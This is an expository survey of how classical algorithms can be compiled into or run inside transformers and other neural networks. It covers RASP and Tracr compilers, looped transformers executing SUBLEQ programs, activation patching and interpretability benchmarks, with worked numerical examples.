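# Running Classical Algorithms Inside Neural Networks: Constructions, Architectures and What Trained Models Compute

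## What does it mean to run an algorithm in a forward pass?

A neural network is a computer program that consists almost entirely of arithmetic on lists of numbers. It multiplies its input by stored numbers called weights, applies a simple nonlinear function to the results, and repeats this through a series of layers to produce an output. One run from input to output is called a forward pass. The weights usually come from training, in which an optimization procedure adjusts them little by little until the outputs fit a large set of examples. Unlike in ordinary software, no programmer chooses the steps a trained network follows, so anyone who wants to know them has to work them out afterwards.

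A classical algorithm is a fixed, finite list of unambiguous steps that turns an input into an output and produces intermediate values along the way, such as the carry in long addition or the lower and upper bounds in binary search. These values matter because two algorithms can give the same output for every input and still compute it differently. A network that sorts lists shows sorting behavior, but it runs merge sort only if merge sort's partly merged lists exist somewhere inside the network and the output depends on them. The theory of causal abstraction makes this requirement formal.

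*A PyTorch Library of Turing-Complete Neural Networks* (Bates, 2026) describes a software package that builds networks that literally run an algorithm. The package takes a description of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, in which a control unit with a finite number of states reads and writes symbols on a tape. From that description it computes, without training, the weights of a network whose forward pass performs exactly one step of the machine. For a machine that checks whether parentheses balance, the network works on a vector of 59 numbers in which every intermediate value of the algorithm has a fixed place: six numbers for the machine's state, five for the symbol under the reading head, seven for the head's position in binary, and so on.

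### The parts of a transformer

Most of the networks discussed here are transformers. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation, and it was later adopted for language models. A transformer works on a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An embedding table turns each token into a vector, and the network adds information about the token's position. From then on, each position has its own vector, called the residual stream.

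Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe this stream as a communication channel. Each layer reads from it through a linear map and adds its result back in. Apart from a rescaling step (layer normalization) that their analysis sets aside, the stream at any depth is therefore the sum of the original embedding and everything earlier layers wrote. Information that one layer writes stays available until a later layer cancels it, and two layers can use separate directions of the vector without interfering with each other. After the last layer, an unembedding table converts the stream into a score for every possible next token.

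A layer has two parts, attention and an MLP. Attention is the only place where information moves between positions. Each attention head computes three vectors from the stream at every position: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query of one position with the keys of the others and returns a weighted average of their values:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all positions as rows, and dₖ is the dimension of a key. The product QKᵀ contains one score for each pair of positions. Softmax exponentiates the scores in each row and divides the results by their sum, giving positive weights that add up to 1. In language models, a causal mask sets the scores of later positions to minus infinity, so each position reads only from itself and earlier positions.

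The MLP then transforms each position separately, using the same weights everywhere in the sequence:

MLP(x) = max(0, xW₁ + b₁) W₂ + b₂

The function max(0, x), which replaces negative numbers with zero, is called ReLU. Vaswani and colleagues used a stream of 512 numbers, eight heads per attention layer and 2,048 ReLU units per MLP. They stacked six such layers, each with its own weights.

### A lookup and a threshold, by hand

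These parts are enough to run small pieces of familiar programs, such as looking up a value in a table. For example, a table with the values 3, 7, 2 and 5 could occupy four positions in the sequence. Each position has a key of four numbers, with a 1 in the slot for its own entry and 0 elsewhere. A position that needs the second entry has the query (0, 20, 0, 0). The dot product of this query with the second key is 20, and its dot product with each of the other keys is 0. Dividing by √4 gives scores of 10 and 0. Softmax then gives the matching entry a weight of e¹⁰/(e¹⁰ + 3), about 0.9999, and each of the others about 0.00005. The head returns 6.9995, which is close enough to 7 for most purposes.

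The result is approximate, and it gets less accurate as the table grows because every additional entry receives a little of the weight. With about 22,000 entries and the same scores, the matching entry would get only half the weight. The gap between the scores therefore has to grow with the logarithm of the table's length or be very large from the start. Bates makes it very large by multiplying the scores by 9,999, so the leftover weight is zero in ordinary computer arithmetic.

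The MLP can make decisions. Take two ReLU units that both receive a number x, one with a bias of 0 and one with a bias of −1, and subtract the second from the first:

ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1)

For x = −2 or x = 0, both terms are 0, so the result is 0. For x = 1 it is 1 − 0 = 1, and for x = 5 it is 5 − 4 = 1. On integers, this tests exactly whether x is at least 1, and changing the biases can move the threshold anywhere else. Between 0 and 1 the function is a ramp, so an input of 0.5 gives 0.5. A steeper ramp placed between two integers removes small errors, such as the one left by the lookup. For example, 2·ReLU(x − 6.25) − 2·ReLU(x − 6.75) equals exactly 1 at both 6.9995 and 7, and exactly 0 at 6.

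Logic gates are even simpler. For inputs that are 0 or 1, ReLU(1 − x) computes NOT and ReLU(x + y − 1) computes AND. Bates builds the whole rule table of a Turing machine this way, with one AND unit for each combination of state and symbol. Exactly one unit is active at each step, and the next weight matrix maps that unit to the new state, the new symbol and the direction of movement.

Some operations take more layers. Binary addition needs exclusive or at every digit, and no single ReLU unit can compute it. In Bates's construction, adding one binary digit with its carry takes eight consecutive layers. The carry has to pass from digit to digit, so moving the head by one square takes 56 layers when the head position has seven digits. There are shallower ways to add, but this example shows how depth grows when each step depends on the result of the one before.

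### One pass, a looped block, many passes

An ordinary transformer has a fixed number of layers, so a longer input gets more positions but no more layers. A single pass can do many computations in parallel, but the number of steps it can do in sequence doesn't grow with the input's length. The known limits on what one pass can compute come from this fixed number of sequential steps.

A looped transformer relaxes the limit by applying the same block of layers repeatedly within one pass, so its depth grows with the number of repetitions while the number of weights stays fixed. Siegelmann and Sontag (1992), in *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets*, had already described the same relation for recurrent networks, whose units feed their outputs back to one another at each clock tick. A network of N units that runs for T ticks unfolds into a circuit of size N times T, with essentially the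 same weights at each level.

Language models also add serial steps by producing one token, appending it to the sequence, and running a new forward pass on the longer sequence. The text so far serves as a memory, so a model that writes out intermediate results before its answer (a chain of thought) can spread a long calculation over many passes. Each pass is still shallow, and a late layer's results can reach the first layer of a later pass only as a written token.

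Claims about what "a transformer" can compute often leave out which of these arrangements they assume. Bates's title calls the networks Turing-complete, meaning that they can carry out any computation that a Turing machine can, and that is correct for a network that runs as many times as the machine needs steps. It would be wrong for one pass. The input "()" alone takes the parenthesis checker nine steps and therefore nine passes, each of which appends a new state vector to a history that the next pass searches. (This makes it a many-pass construction, even though the passes write whole vectors where a language model would write tokens.)

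### Existence, training and use

Such constructions predate transformers. McCulloch and Pitts (1943), in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, modeled the neuron as an all-or-none unit that fires when enough of its inputs fire. They gave a method for building nets from logical expressions and stated that such nets, given a tape to write on, compute exactly what a Turing machine computes. Siegelmann and Sontag later replaced the tape by storing the memory in the network's activations, as the digits of a fraction between 0 and 1. They proved that a recurrent network of 1,058 units can simulate a universal Turing machine, one that runs any program. This needs numbers of unlimited precision. In 64-bit arithmetic, Bates's one-layer version of the idea becomes unreliable after about eight removals from memory. Two decades after the proof, Graves, Wayne and Danihelka (2014),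 in *Neural Turing Machines*, remarked that what is possible in principle is not always simple in practice. They connected a network to an external memory through a softmax lookup much like the one above and trained it on examples to copy, sort and recall sequences.

The 1943 and 1992 papers show that weights implementing an algorithm exist. Only training experiments or a theory of training can settle whether training finds such weights. Determining whether a particular trained model uses the algorithm requires examining that model.

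A small experiment in *The Impossibility of Inverse Permutation Learning in Transformer Models* (2025) shows how these claims differ. The task is to undo a permutation by restoring a shuffled sequence to its original order. With a causal mask, the setting of the paper's impossibility result, the trained network had a mean squared error of about 2.5, the level of random guessing. More training would not help if no weights can solve the task. Without the mask, the paper gives explicit weights that solve the task, and training also succeeded, with an error of about 0.00015. The trained weights differed from those in the proof, though both sets work, so the proof and the low error do not establish which solution the network learned.

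McCulloch and Pitts noted that indefinitely many different nets realize any given logical expression, and that "inference from any sample of overt behavior to nervous nets is not unique". They also showed how to replace a net that learns with an equivalent net of fixed connections, but warned that this equivalence was not a factual explanation of learning. Bates notes that every weight in a compiled network has a known function, whereas training can leave a layer's units permuted, rescaled and entangled, with H! possible orderings for H units. Entanglement is a more serious obstacle than reordering, because a unit does the same job in any position, but no single unit in an entangled layer holds the value one is looking for.

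Behavior gives some evidence about the procedure. Graves and colleagues trained their network to copy sequences of up to 20 vectors, then tested it on longer ones. It made very few mistakes at lengths 30 and 50, and at 120 it duplicated one vector, which pushed everything after it one place back. An LSTM, a standard recurrent network of the time, failed on sequences not much longer than 20. Records of the successful network's memory showed that it wrote each vector to the next free location, returned to the start, and read the locations in the same order. Graves and colleagues summarized this procedure in a dozen lines of pseudocode. The records are good evidence for a copying algorithm, but a recorded value may play no part in producing the output. Showing that the output depends on a value requires changing that value and checking whether the output changes.

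Activation patching makes such a change using two similar inputs. For example, *PatchLens* (2026) saves a language model's internal activations on "The Eiffel Tower is in", which the model completes with "Paris". It then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in", where the usual answer is "Rome", but replaces the activation at one layer and position with the saved one. If the answer shifts toward "Paris", that activation carries information that distinguishes the two inputs and that the output depends on.

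Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that the direction of copying matters. The clean input produces the behavior, and the corrupted input is an altered version of it. Copying a clean activation into a corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behavior, while copying a corrupted activation into a clean run tests whether the original was necessary. The two tests can give different results. If either of two components can produce the behavior alone, corrupting just one changes nothing, so a researcher who looked only for necessary components would miss both. If the behavior requires both, restoring just one changes nothing.

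How much this matters depends on the network. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) ranked the attention heads of several language models by importance, once in each direction. For GPT-2 medium, a language model from 2019, the two rankings had a correlation of only 0.15 on one task, which was to choose the right name to end a sentence such as "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to". The rankings differed because the effect of one component depends on the state of the others. They also tested 129 small transformers made with Tracr, a compiler that turns programs into transformer weights. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations match a transformer's. In 99 of these transformers, the interaction was practically zero for every component and input pair, because Tracr gives each program variable its own directions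 in the residual stream and each operation reads only the variables it needs. Compiled networks are therefore an unusually easy test for a patching method.

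## How is an algorithm written into a transformer's weights?

Setting weights by hand works for a lookup or a logic gate but is laborious for an algorithm with several steps. A programmer can instead write the algorithm as a short program in RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing) and have a compiler set the weights. *Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced the language.

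### The operations of RASP

Every variable in a RASP program is a sequence with one value for each input position. A program starts with two variables, the tokens and their positions, which are called indices. For the input "hey", the tokens are h, e and y and the indices are 0, 1 and 2.

Elementwise operations compute a new value at each position from the values already there. For example, they can add one to the index or check whether the token is "e". They correspond to the MLP, which also works on each position separately.

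Two operations, *select* and *aggregate*, move information between positions and together make one attention head. *Select* compares every position with every other and produces a table of true and false entries, much as an attention head compares queries with keys. *Aggregate* then averages a variable over the positions selected in each row of the table, as the head averages values. If a row selects only one position, the average is a copy of the value there. For example, if the first position selects the last, the second selects the second-to-last, and so on, aggregating the tokens turns "hey" into "yeh".

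The last operation, *selector width*, counts how many positions each row selects. Attention can only average, so it has to count indirectly, as the next example shows.

RASP has no loops that depend on the input, because a standard transformer has a fixed number of layers. Weiss and colleagues' compiler works out how many layers and heads a program needs, but it does not produce weights. Reversing a sequence, for instance, takes two layers, since one head must find the length before another can use it. When Weiss and colleagues trained transformers of the predicted sizes on eight tasks, the best model for each task reached between 96% and 100% accuracy. With one layer instead of two, average accuracy on reversal fell from 99.9% to 23.1%. Accuracy on sorting barely fell with the same change, apparently because the smaller network counted how often each symbol of the limited alphabet occurred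 and used the counts to produce the sorted order. A RASP program therefore gives only an upper bound on the size a task needs.

### Counting the letters in "a b a"

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, supplied the missing step from program to weights. Their compiler, Tracr, accepts a slightly restricted form of RASP. A program that counts how often each token occurs takes two lines:

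same = select(tokens, tokens, ==)
count = selector_width(same)

For "a b a", the program should output 2, 1, 2. Tracr first turns the program into a graph of operations and lists every value that each variable can take, which requires a fixed vocabulary and a maximum length. With the letters a and b and inputs of at most three letters, a count can only be 0, 1, 2 or 3. Tracr then translates each operation into an attention head or an MLP and assigns these blocks to layers so that each comes after the blocks it depends on. Finally, it reserves separate directions of the residual stream for each variable and assembles the weight matrices.

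The compiled network reads a start token followed by "a", "b" and "a". Each token is a vector with a 1 in its own slot. The query and key matrices give a pair of letters a score of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. An extra term gives the start token a score of 1 from every position. Tracr multiplies all scores by 100 before the softmax, so at the first "a" the scores are 100 for the start token, 100 for each "a" and 0 for "b". The softmax splits the weight equally among the three high scores and leaves about 10⁻⁴⁴ for "b".

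The value that the head averages is 1 at the start token and 0 everywhere else. If a position selects w letters, the start token is one of w + 1 positions sharing the weight, so the head returns

x = 1/(1 + w)

| Reading position | Weight on start | on a | on b | on a | Head's output x | Count after the MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| first a | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2 |
| b | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
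| second a | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2 |

The MLP recovers the count as w = 1/x − 1. A ReLU network cannot divide exactly, but x can only be 1, 1/2, 1/3 or 1/4, so the MLP's first layer sorts x into buckets around these values and its second layer writes the matching count. One way to do this is to start from 3 and subtract 1 for each of the thresholds 0.29, 0.42 and 0.75 that x exceeds, using steep ramps made of ReLU units to test each threshold. For example, x = 1/3 exceeds only 0.29, so the result is 2.

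The buckets narrow quickly as the count grows, and the values of x for counts of 100 and 101 differ by only about 0.0001. The example also assumes that every position can attend to the whole input, as in most of the programs that Lindner and colleagues describe. With a causal mask, the first "a" could not attend to the second, and its count would be 1.

Replacing "equal to" with "less than or equal to" in the first line gives each number's rank instead of its count. A second attention head can then move every number to the position that matches its rank, which sorts the list if it has no duplicates.

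Some RASP programs that join two selections with "and" or "or" don't compile directly. Adding the scores of the two selections gives 2 where both conditions hold and 1 where only one does. After the scores are multiplied by 100, the positions with a score of 2 take practically all the attention weight. That is correct for "and", but "or" should weight both kinds of position equally. Lindner and colleagues proved that no choice of score matrix fixes this in general. The programmer can instead have an MLP combine the variables into pairs first, but this requires as many dimensions as the product of the numbers of values the variables can take.

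### Dialects with exact limits

Tracr's networks are approximate and work only up to a chosen input length. Two stricter dialects of RASP are somewhat less convenient, but they come with theorems that cover every input length.

B-RASP programs operate only on true and false values. An attention operation finds the leftmost or rightmost position that meets a condition and copies a truth value from it, or uses a default value if no position does. This is enough to test whether the previous symbol is an opening bracket, or whether brackets nested at most two deep all match. In *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages*, Yang, Chiang and Angluin (2023) proved that B-RASP programs can be translated to and from transformers in which each head reads from exactly one position, no position reads from itself, and there are no position embeddings.

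Both recognize the star-free languages, the sets of strings that can be built from single symbols with union, concatenation and complement. Repetitions of "ab" form such a set, because one can define them by excluding every string that starts with b, ends with a, or contains a doubled letter. Strings made up only of an even number of a's do not form such a set, so no B-RASP program recognizes them.

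C-RASP adds counting. *Counting Like Transformers* (Yang and Chiang, 2024) gives a C-RASP program that recognizes balanced parentheses of any depth. At each position, the program counts the opening and closing parentheses so far and marks a violation if there are more closing ones. It accepts the string if the final totals are equal and there are no violations. The string "())(" has equal totals but is rejected because its third symbol brings the count to two closing parentheses and only one opening. C-RASP can also recognize strings of some a's followed by the same number of b's and then the same number of c's, which B-RASP cannot do.

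Yang and Chiang's compiler produces ordinary softmax transformers that are exact at any input length. As in Tracr, attention averages, so a count C at position i becomes C/(i + 1). The network doesn't need to recover C, because C-RASP only compares counts, and dividing both by the same number doesn't change which is larger. The construction also includes layer normalization, which Tracr omits. It stores each value together with its negative, so the vector's mean is always zero and normalization only rescales the vector.

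*From Expressivity to Sample Complexity* (2026) restates an earlier theorem that C-RASP programs with counts nested k deep recognize the same languages as transformers with k layers and fixed-precision numbers. The parentheses program has depth 2 because it counts violations, each of which it detects by comparing counts. C-RASP programs are also simple enough to check automatically. In *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)*, Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026) translated C-RASP into a language that already had verification tools.

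*What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) uses RASP-L, a causal dialect of RASP, to study length generalization. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) uses another dialect, D-RASP, to recover programs from trained models.

### Loops, and what training misses

*ALTA* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a language and compiler that allow loops. An ALTA program describes one layer, and the compiled network repeats that layer with the same weights until a stopping condition holds.

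The example program computes parity, which is whether a string of bits contains an even or odd number of ones. Each position stores a parity bit, which starts as the input bit, and a flag for whether it has finished. Only the first position starts finished. In every layer, an unfinished position whose left neighbor has finished replaces its parity bit with the exclusive or of that bit and its neighbor's, and marks itself finished. For the input 1, 0, 1, the parity bits become 1, 1, 1 after one layer and 1, 1, 0 after two. An input of length N takes N − 1 layers. The program uses fixed position numbers to find the neighbor, and a variant that uses relative positions works at any length.

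ALTA also makes complicated MLPs smaller. Tracr stores a function of several variables as a table with an entry for every combination of values, while ALTA stores only the rules that change a variable's value, with one hidden unit per rule. Shaw and colleagues wrote an ALTA program for SCAN, a benchmark that turns commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. The program's variables have more than 10⁶⁰ possible combinations of values, but its MLP needs fewer than 2,000 hidden units. Other ALTA programs include one that adds numbers of any length and an interpreter for a one-instruction computer, which can run more than one algorithm.

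These programs show what a transformer can express. To find out why training misses such solutions, Shaw and colleagues ran a program on every training input and recorded all its variables before and after each step. They then used these execution traces to train the MLP to reproduce the steps. The attention weights still came from the compiler, so this is a much easier problem than ordinary training.

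For parity, the training inputs had up to 20 bits and the test inputs had 21 to 40. Compiled networks were always correct. With traces, the results depended on the program:

- The version with relative positions generalized to all the longer inputs.
- The version with fixed position numbers failed beyond 20 bits, since training had never covered those positions.
- A program that adds up the ones in a single layer and then checks whether the total is even failed when an input had more ones than any training example.

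Shaw and colleagues could predict these outcomes without training a model by deleting every rule and condition that made no difference on the training inputs, then running the rest on the test inputs. They also proved that when such a deletion is possible, some of the compiled MLP's weights can change without affecting any training prediction, so the training data do not determine those weights.

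When trained only on inputs and answers, all the transformers tested behaved like the program that adds up the ones. They failed on larger totals, even though networks with shared weights and enough layers could have run the step-by-step method at least up to a length equal to their number of layers. A preference for fewer rules doesn't explain this, because after the deletions the step-by-step program with relative positions had 7 rules and the adding program had 31. The adding program did, however, need the fewest layers. Results on SCAN were similar. The compiled network got every example right with up to 512 layers, while trained transformers with as many as 256 encoder and 256 decoder layers did poorly on the hard test sets.

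### How compiled weights differ from trained ones

Compiled networks are more orderly than trained ones. Tracr reserves directions in the residual stream for each variable in every layer, even if only one layer uses them. Each head divides its attention almost equally among the selected positions and gives practically none to the rest. There is no layer normalization. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) notes that most of the weights and activations are zero. Trained networks spread their weights more evenly, and they may store more features than they have dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap (superposition).

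Lindner and colleagues tried to make compiled networks more realistic by compressing them. They froze the original weights and placed one trainable matrix between the residual stream and every layer, so that the network had to work with fewer dimensions. They trained the matrix to make the compressed network match both the final output and the output of each layer of the original.

One test program computes what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". Its 14 dimensions could shrink to 6 with essentially no loss. At 8 dimensions, the compression matrix mostly gave separate directions to the variables that mattered, discarded the slots for other letters, and stored the position slots in overlapping directions. Principal component analysis, a standard compression method, did not keep the important variables in this way.

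After compression, the sorting program still sorted almost perfectly, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the original's, where 1 means the same direction. Lindner and colleagues traced the difference to the variable for each number's target position. The original used a separate slot for every possible position, while the compressed network apparently stored the position as a single number. So the compiler's labels no longer described the network exactly, even though training could change only one matrix and explicitly rewarded preserving every layer's output.

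### Test cases with known answers

The known structure of compiled networks makes them useful for testing interpretability methods, which researchers use to work out how a network computes its output. Many of these methods look for a circuit, a small set of components and connections responsible for a behavior. Nobody knows the correct circuit in an ordinary language model, so it is hard to tell whether a method has found it.

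Thurnherr and Scheurer (2024), in *TracrBench*, collected 121 RASP programs and their compiled transformers, the largest with 2.7 million parameters. They had hoped language models would write the programs, but GPT-4-turbo, a leading model at the time, solved only 57 of 101 test problems (56%) in RASP with five attempts at each, compared with 96% in Python. They therefore wrote many of the programs themselves. They recommend using the collection to test methods but warn against developing methods on it, because a method could come to rely on the weights being far simpler than trained ones.

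InterpBench addresses this weakness with 86 small transformers that have known circuits but more natural weights. Gupta and colleagues based 85 of them on Tracr programs and one on a simplified circuit from GPT-2. They trained each network on examples while repeatedly swapping activations between inputs. When they swapped a component that matched a variable in the original program, they swapped that variable too and penalized any difference in the results. Earlier work had used this method, but it allowed components without a counterpart in the program to influence the output. To prevent this, Gupta and colleagues also penalized any change in the output when they swapped one of those components.

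Gupta and colleagues used 16 of these networks to find differences in performance between methods that earlier comparisons had not separated. ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, clearly beat subnetwork probing, which learns from gradients which components to keep. ACDC was statistically indistinguishable from a gradient method called EAP with integrated gradients, while plain EAP did poorly. The benchmark itself may explain some of these differences, since they found that its networks had unusually small gradients, which would put gradient methods at a disadvantage. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) found that in three other comparisons of predicted and true circuits on 16 InterpBench cases, 72% to 81% of the errors were missing connections and the rest were false connections.

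Such networks are hard to make in large numbers. In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) applied the InterpBench training procedure to 30 programs from TracrBench, and only 8 of the resulting networks passed their check.

The known circuits have also exposed a problem with faithfulness, the usual score for a proposed circuit. Faithfulness measures how well the network's output is preserved when a researcher replaces the signals from everything outside the circuit. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) altered known circuits while keeping their size fixed, then checked whether the circuit that better reproduced the network's answers on new inputs also had the higher faithfulness score. When the replacement signals came from other inputs, the worse of two altered circuits scored higher in 0.7% to 16.3% of pairs, depending on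 the InterpBench task. An altered circuit sometimes scored higher than the true one, though with this kind of replacement the loss in those cases averaged less than half a percentage point.

Replacing the signals with zeros was far less reliable. On one task, a wrong circuit then scored better than the true one in 71.7% of comparisons, and these wrong circuits matched the network's answers 61 percentage points less often. InterpBench networks may be especially vulnerable because they were trained with swapped activations and never with zeros. Gupta and colleagues had already noticed that zeroing components outside the circuit could change the output. But Geng and colleagues found a similar effect in an ordinary pretrained language model completing a range of years. Switching to zeros there raised the error rate in comparisons between altered circuits from 4.4% to 53.4%.

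## Can a transformer work as a general-purpose computer?

Compilers such as Tracr produce a new network for every program. An ordinary computer keeps the same hardware and reads each program from memory, which also holds the data. Giannou, Rajput and colleagues (2023) showed in *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers* that a looped transformer can do the same. Its weights serve as the hardware, and its input sequence holds the program and its data. Each pass through the layers executes one instruction and updates the sequence, so a long program needs more passes but no more layers.

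### A machine with one instruction

The machine's only instruction is SUBLEQ, short for "subtract and branch if less than or equal to zero". It takes three addresses, a, b and c:

mem[b] = mem[b] − mem[a]
if mem[b] ≤ 0, go to instruction c; otherwise go to the next instruction

SUBLEQ is enough to write any program, though the program is often long. Addition takes two subtractions. Subtracting x from a cell that contains 0 leaves −x, and subtracting −x from y gives y + x. Subtracting a cell from itself always gives 0, so it works as an unconditional jump, and jumping backwards makes a loop. Giannou and colleagues prove that their version of SUBLEQ is Turing-complete if memory is unlimited, but any particular network, like a physical computer, has a fixed number of memory cells.

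The input is a table of numbers with one column for each position in the sequence. Some columns serve as a scratchpad, some as memory cells, and the rest hold one instruction each. Every column except the working scratchpad column contains its own address in binary, with −1 representing 0. The scratchpad contains the program counter, which is the address of the next instruction. An address among n columns has log₂ n digits, so the height of the columns grows slowly as programs get longer.

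Here is a small example with eight columns and four-bit integers:

| Column | Role | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | scratchpad | program counter: 5 |
| 1 | memory | 0 |
| 2 | memory | −1 |
| 3 | memory | 5 |
| 4 | memory | 3 |
| 5 | instruction | a = 3, b = 4, c = 7 |
| 6 | instruction | (skipped in this run) |
| 7 | instruction | a = 1, b = 2, c = 7 |

The instruction in column 5 should subtract 5 from 3, store −2 in column 4 and jump to column 7.

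The first layer fetches the instruction. The number 5 is 101 in binary, so the scratchpad's query is (1, −1, 1). Its dot product with the address of column 5 is 3, and with every other address it is at most 1. Multiplying the scores by a large constant leaves practically no weight on the wrong columns. However, the construction uses the same matrix for queries and keys, so the scratchpad also matches itself with a score of 3, and the head returns the average of the scratchpad's old contents and the instruction. The MLP doubles this average and subtracts the old contents, which leaves the instruction. It does this only where a marker identifies the scratchpad, so the other columns don't change.

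In the second layer, two heads use the addresses 3 and 4 in the same way to copy the values 5 and 3 into the scratchpad.

The MLPs of the following layers subtract using two's complement, the standard binary code for signed integers, in which flipping every digit of a number and adding 1 gives its negative. The number 5 is 0101, which becomes 1010 and then 1011, the code for −5. Adding this to 0011, which is 3, gives 1110, or −2. Each addition needs only one hidden layer with eight ReLU units per digit, whereas Bates's network took eight layers per digit. The network doesn't have to pass a carry from one digit to the next, because each digit of a sum depends only on the combined value of the digits at and below that place. A unit can compute this value with the weights 1, 2, 4 and so on, and a few thresholds then give the digit.

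Another attention head writes the result back, this time with the memory columns attending to the scratchpad. The address of column 4 matches the pointer b in the scratchpad, so −2 replaces the 3 in column 4.

The network then has to choose the next instruction. It computes a flag that is 1 if the result is zero or negative and 0 otherwise, and adds 1 to the program counter to get 6. Writing p₆ and p₇ for the two candidate addresses in ±1 form, the MLP computes

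next = 2·ReLU(p₆ − flag) + 2·ReLU(p₇ − (1 − flag)) − 1

Here p₆ is (1, 1, −1) and p₇ is (1, 1, 1). When the flag is 1, the first term is (0, 0, 0) and the second is (2, 2, 2), so the result is (1, 1, 1), which is address 7. When the flag is 0, the result is (1, 1, −1), which is address 6.

Softmax leaves small errors in everything the heads copy. A final layer uses steep ramps to push each entry back to its exact value, so the errors do not build up over thousands of instructions.

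On the next repetition, the instruction in column 7 subtracts 0 from −1 and stores −1 again. Since the result is negative, the program jumps to column 7, which holds the same instruction. Further repetitions leave the table unchanged, so the program has ended. According to Giannou and colleagues, the whole cycle takes nine layers with two heads.

### From subtraction to linear algebra

Running numerical algorithms through single subtractions would be very slow, so Giannou and colleagues generalized the instruction. They call the new version FLEQ:

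mem[c] = f(mem[a], mem[b])
if mem[flag] ≤ 0, go to instruction p

The function f comes from a fixed set, and each function in the set is implemented by a small transformer block with its own area of the scratchpad. Memory locations can now hold whole matrices. The total depth is nine layers plus the depth of the deepest block. Transposing a matrix takes four layers, so the matrix programs run on 13 layers.

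Matrix multiplication suits attention because the entries of a product are dot products, and a head already computes dot products as scores. However, softmax exponentiates these scores. To make the weights almost linear in the scores, the construction includes one very large constant score, which dominates the softmax denominator and keeps it nearly constant. For small scores, eˣ is close to 1 + x, so the weights are then almost linear.

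With multiplication, subtraction and transposition on the menu, a short program can invert a matrix A by Newton's method, which improves a guess X step by step:

X ← X(2I − AX)

Here I is the identity matrix, and the same formula works for single numbers. With a first guess of 0.1 for 1/4, it gives 0.1 × (2 − 0.4) = 0.16, then 0.2176, 0.2458 and 0.2499. In FLEQ, each step is one pass through a loop of six instructions, which multiply, subtract, transpose, multiply again, advance a counter, and jump back if the counter is still zero or below. The transformer uses the same 13 layers however many steps it runs.

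Power iteration works similarly. It finds a matrix's dominant eigenvector, the direction that the matrix stretches the most, by repeatedly multiplying a starting vector by the matrix and then scaling the result to length 1. The scaling requires 1/√S, where S is the squared length. The program computes this with a second Newton loop, x ← x(3/2 − Sx²/2), because the sum of sigmoid curves that FLEQ could use instead would leave an error. Other FLEQ programs implement a calculator and train a small network by gradient descent.

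These constructions were theoretical. Giannou and colleagues left it to future work to implement the matrix operations and measure how their errors depend on the chosen constants.

### A computer that can only append

A language model can append tokens to its sequence but can't overwrite earlier ones. *Can LLMs Be Computers?* (Tzamos, 2026) describes a computer that works under this restriction, built at the AI company Percepta. It interprets WebAssembly, a low-level instruction set that compilers can produce from C and other languages. The network is a small transformer with seven layers and a residual stream of 36 numbers. Each layer has 18 heads, so each head works with vectors of only two numbers. According to Percepta's *Field Notes* (2026), it runs arbitrary C programs for millions of steps. Percepta has also released code for compiling programs into transformer weights.

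To add 3 and 5, the network receives a program of four instructions: put 3 on the stack, put 5 on the stack, add, and output. A stack is a pile of values that a program adds to and removes from at the top. The network then writes a trace, which is a record of the execution, using at most five tokens per instruction. It writes the value 3 as four bytes, followed by a token recording that the stack has grown by one, and does the same for 5. Next it writes 8 with a token recording that the stack has shrunk by one, since the addition removed two values and put back one. Finally, it outputs 8 and halts.

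The trace never contains the machine's full state, so the network has to reconstruct what it needs from earlier tokens. Some quantities, such as the depth of the stack, are running totals. After the changes +1, +1 and −1, the depth is 1. A head that attends equally to all three changes returns their average, 1/3, and multiplying by the number of tokens recovers the total.

Reading a memory cell requires finding the token that last wrote to it. Each write to address j gets the key (2j, −j²), and a read from address i uses the query (i, 1). The score is

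(i, 1) · (2j, −j²) = 2ij − j² = i² − (i − j)²

The term i² is the same for every key, and (i − j)² is zero only when j = i, so the correct address always scores highest. For i = 3, the addresses 1 to 5 score 5, 8, 9, 8 and 5. If each key were a single number, the score would be a fixed multiple of that number, so only the largest or smallest key could ever score highest.

With this formula, the correct address scores only 1 higher than its neighbors, while the scores grow with i². In 32-bit arithmetic, rounding can erase that difference once addresses pass a few thousand. In 64-bit arithmetic, the formula works for addresses up to tens of millions. Repeated writes to the same address also have identical keys, and Percepta's heads average the values when keys tie. To make the lookup return the latest write, it would be enough to add a bonus to the key's second number that grows over time but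 stays below 1, which would break ties without giving a wrong address the highest score.

Two-dimensional keys also make the search fast. Ordinary attention compares each new token's query with every earlier key, so the work per token grows in proportion to the length of the trace. Keys with two numbers are points in a plane, and a key's score measures how far its point lies in the direction of the query. The highest-scoring key is always at a corner of the convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains all the points. Around the hull, the scores rise from the lowest to the highest and then fall again. Comparing the scores of two neighboring corners therefore shows on which side the highest-scoring key lies, and each comparison can rule out about half of the remaining candidates.

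Among a million keys, this search takes about 20 comparisons. Over a trace of a million tokens, each head needs roughly 20 million comparisons instead of 500 billion. For memory lookups, the keys (2j, −j²) all lie on a parabola, so each distinct address is a corner of the hull, none can be discarded in advance, and the savings come entirely from the ordering.

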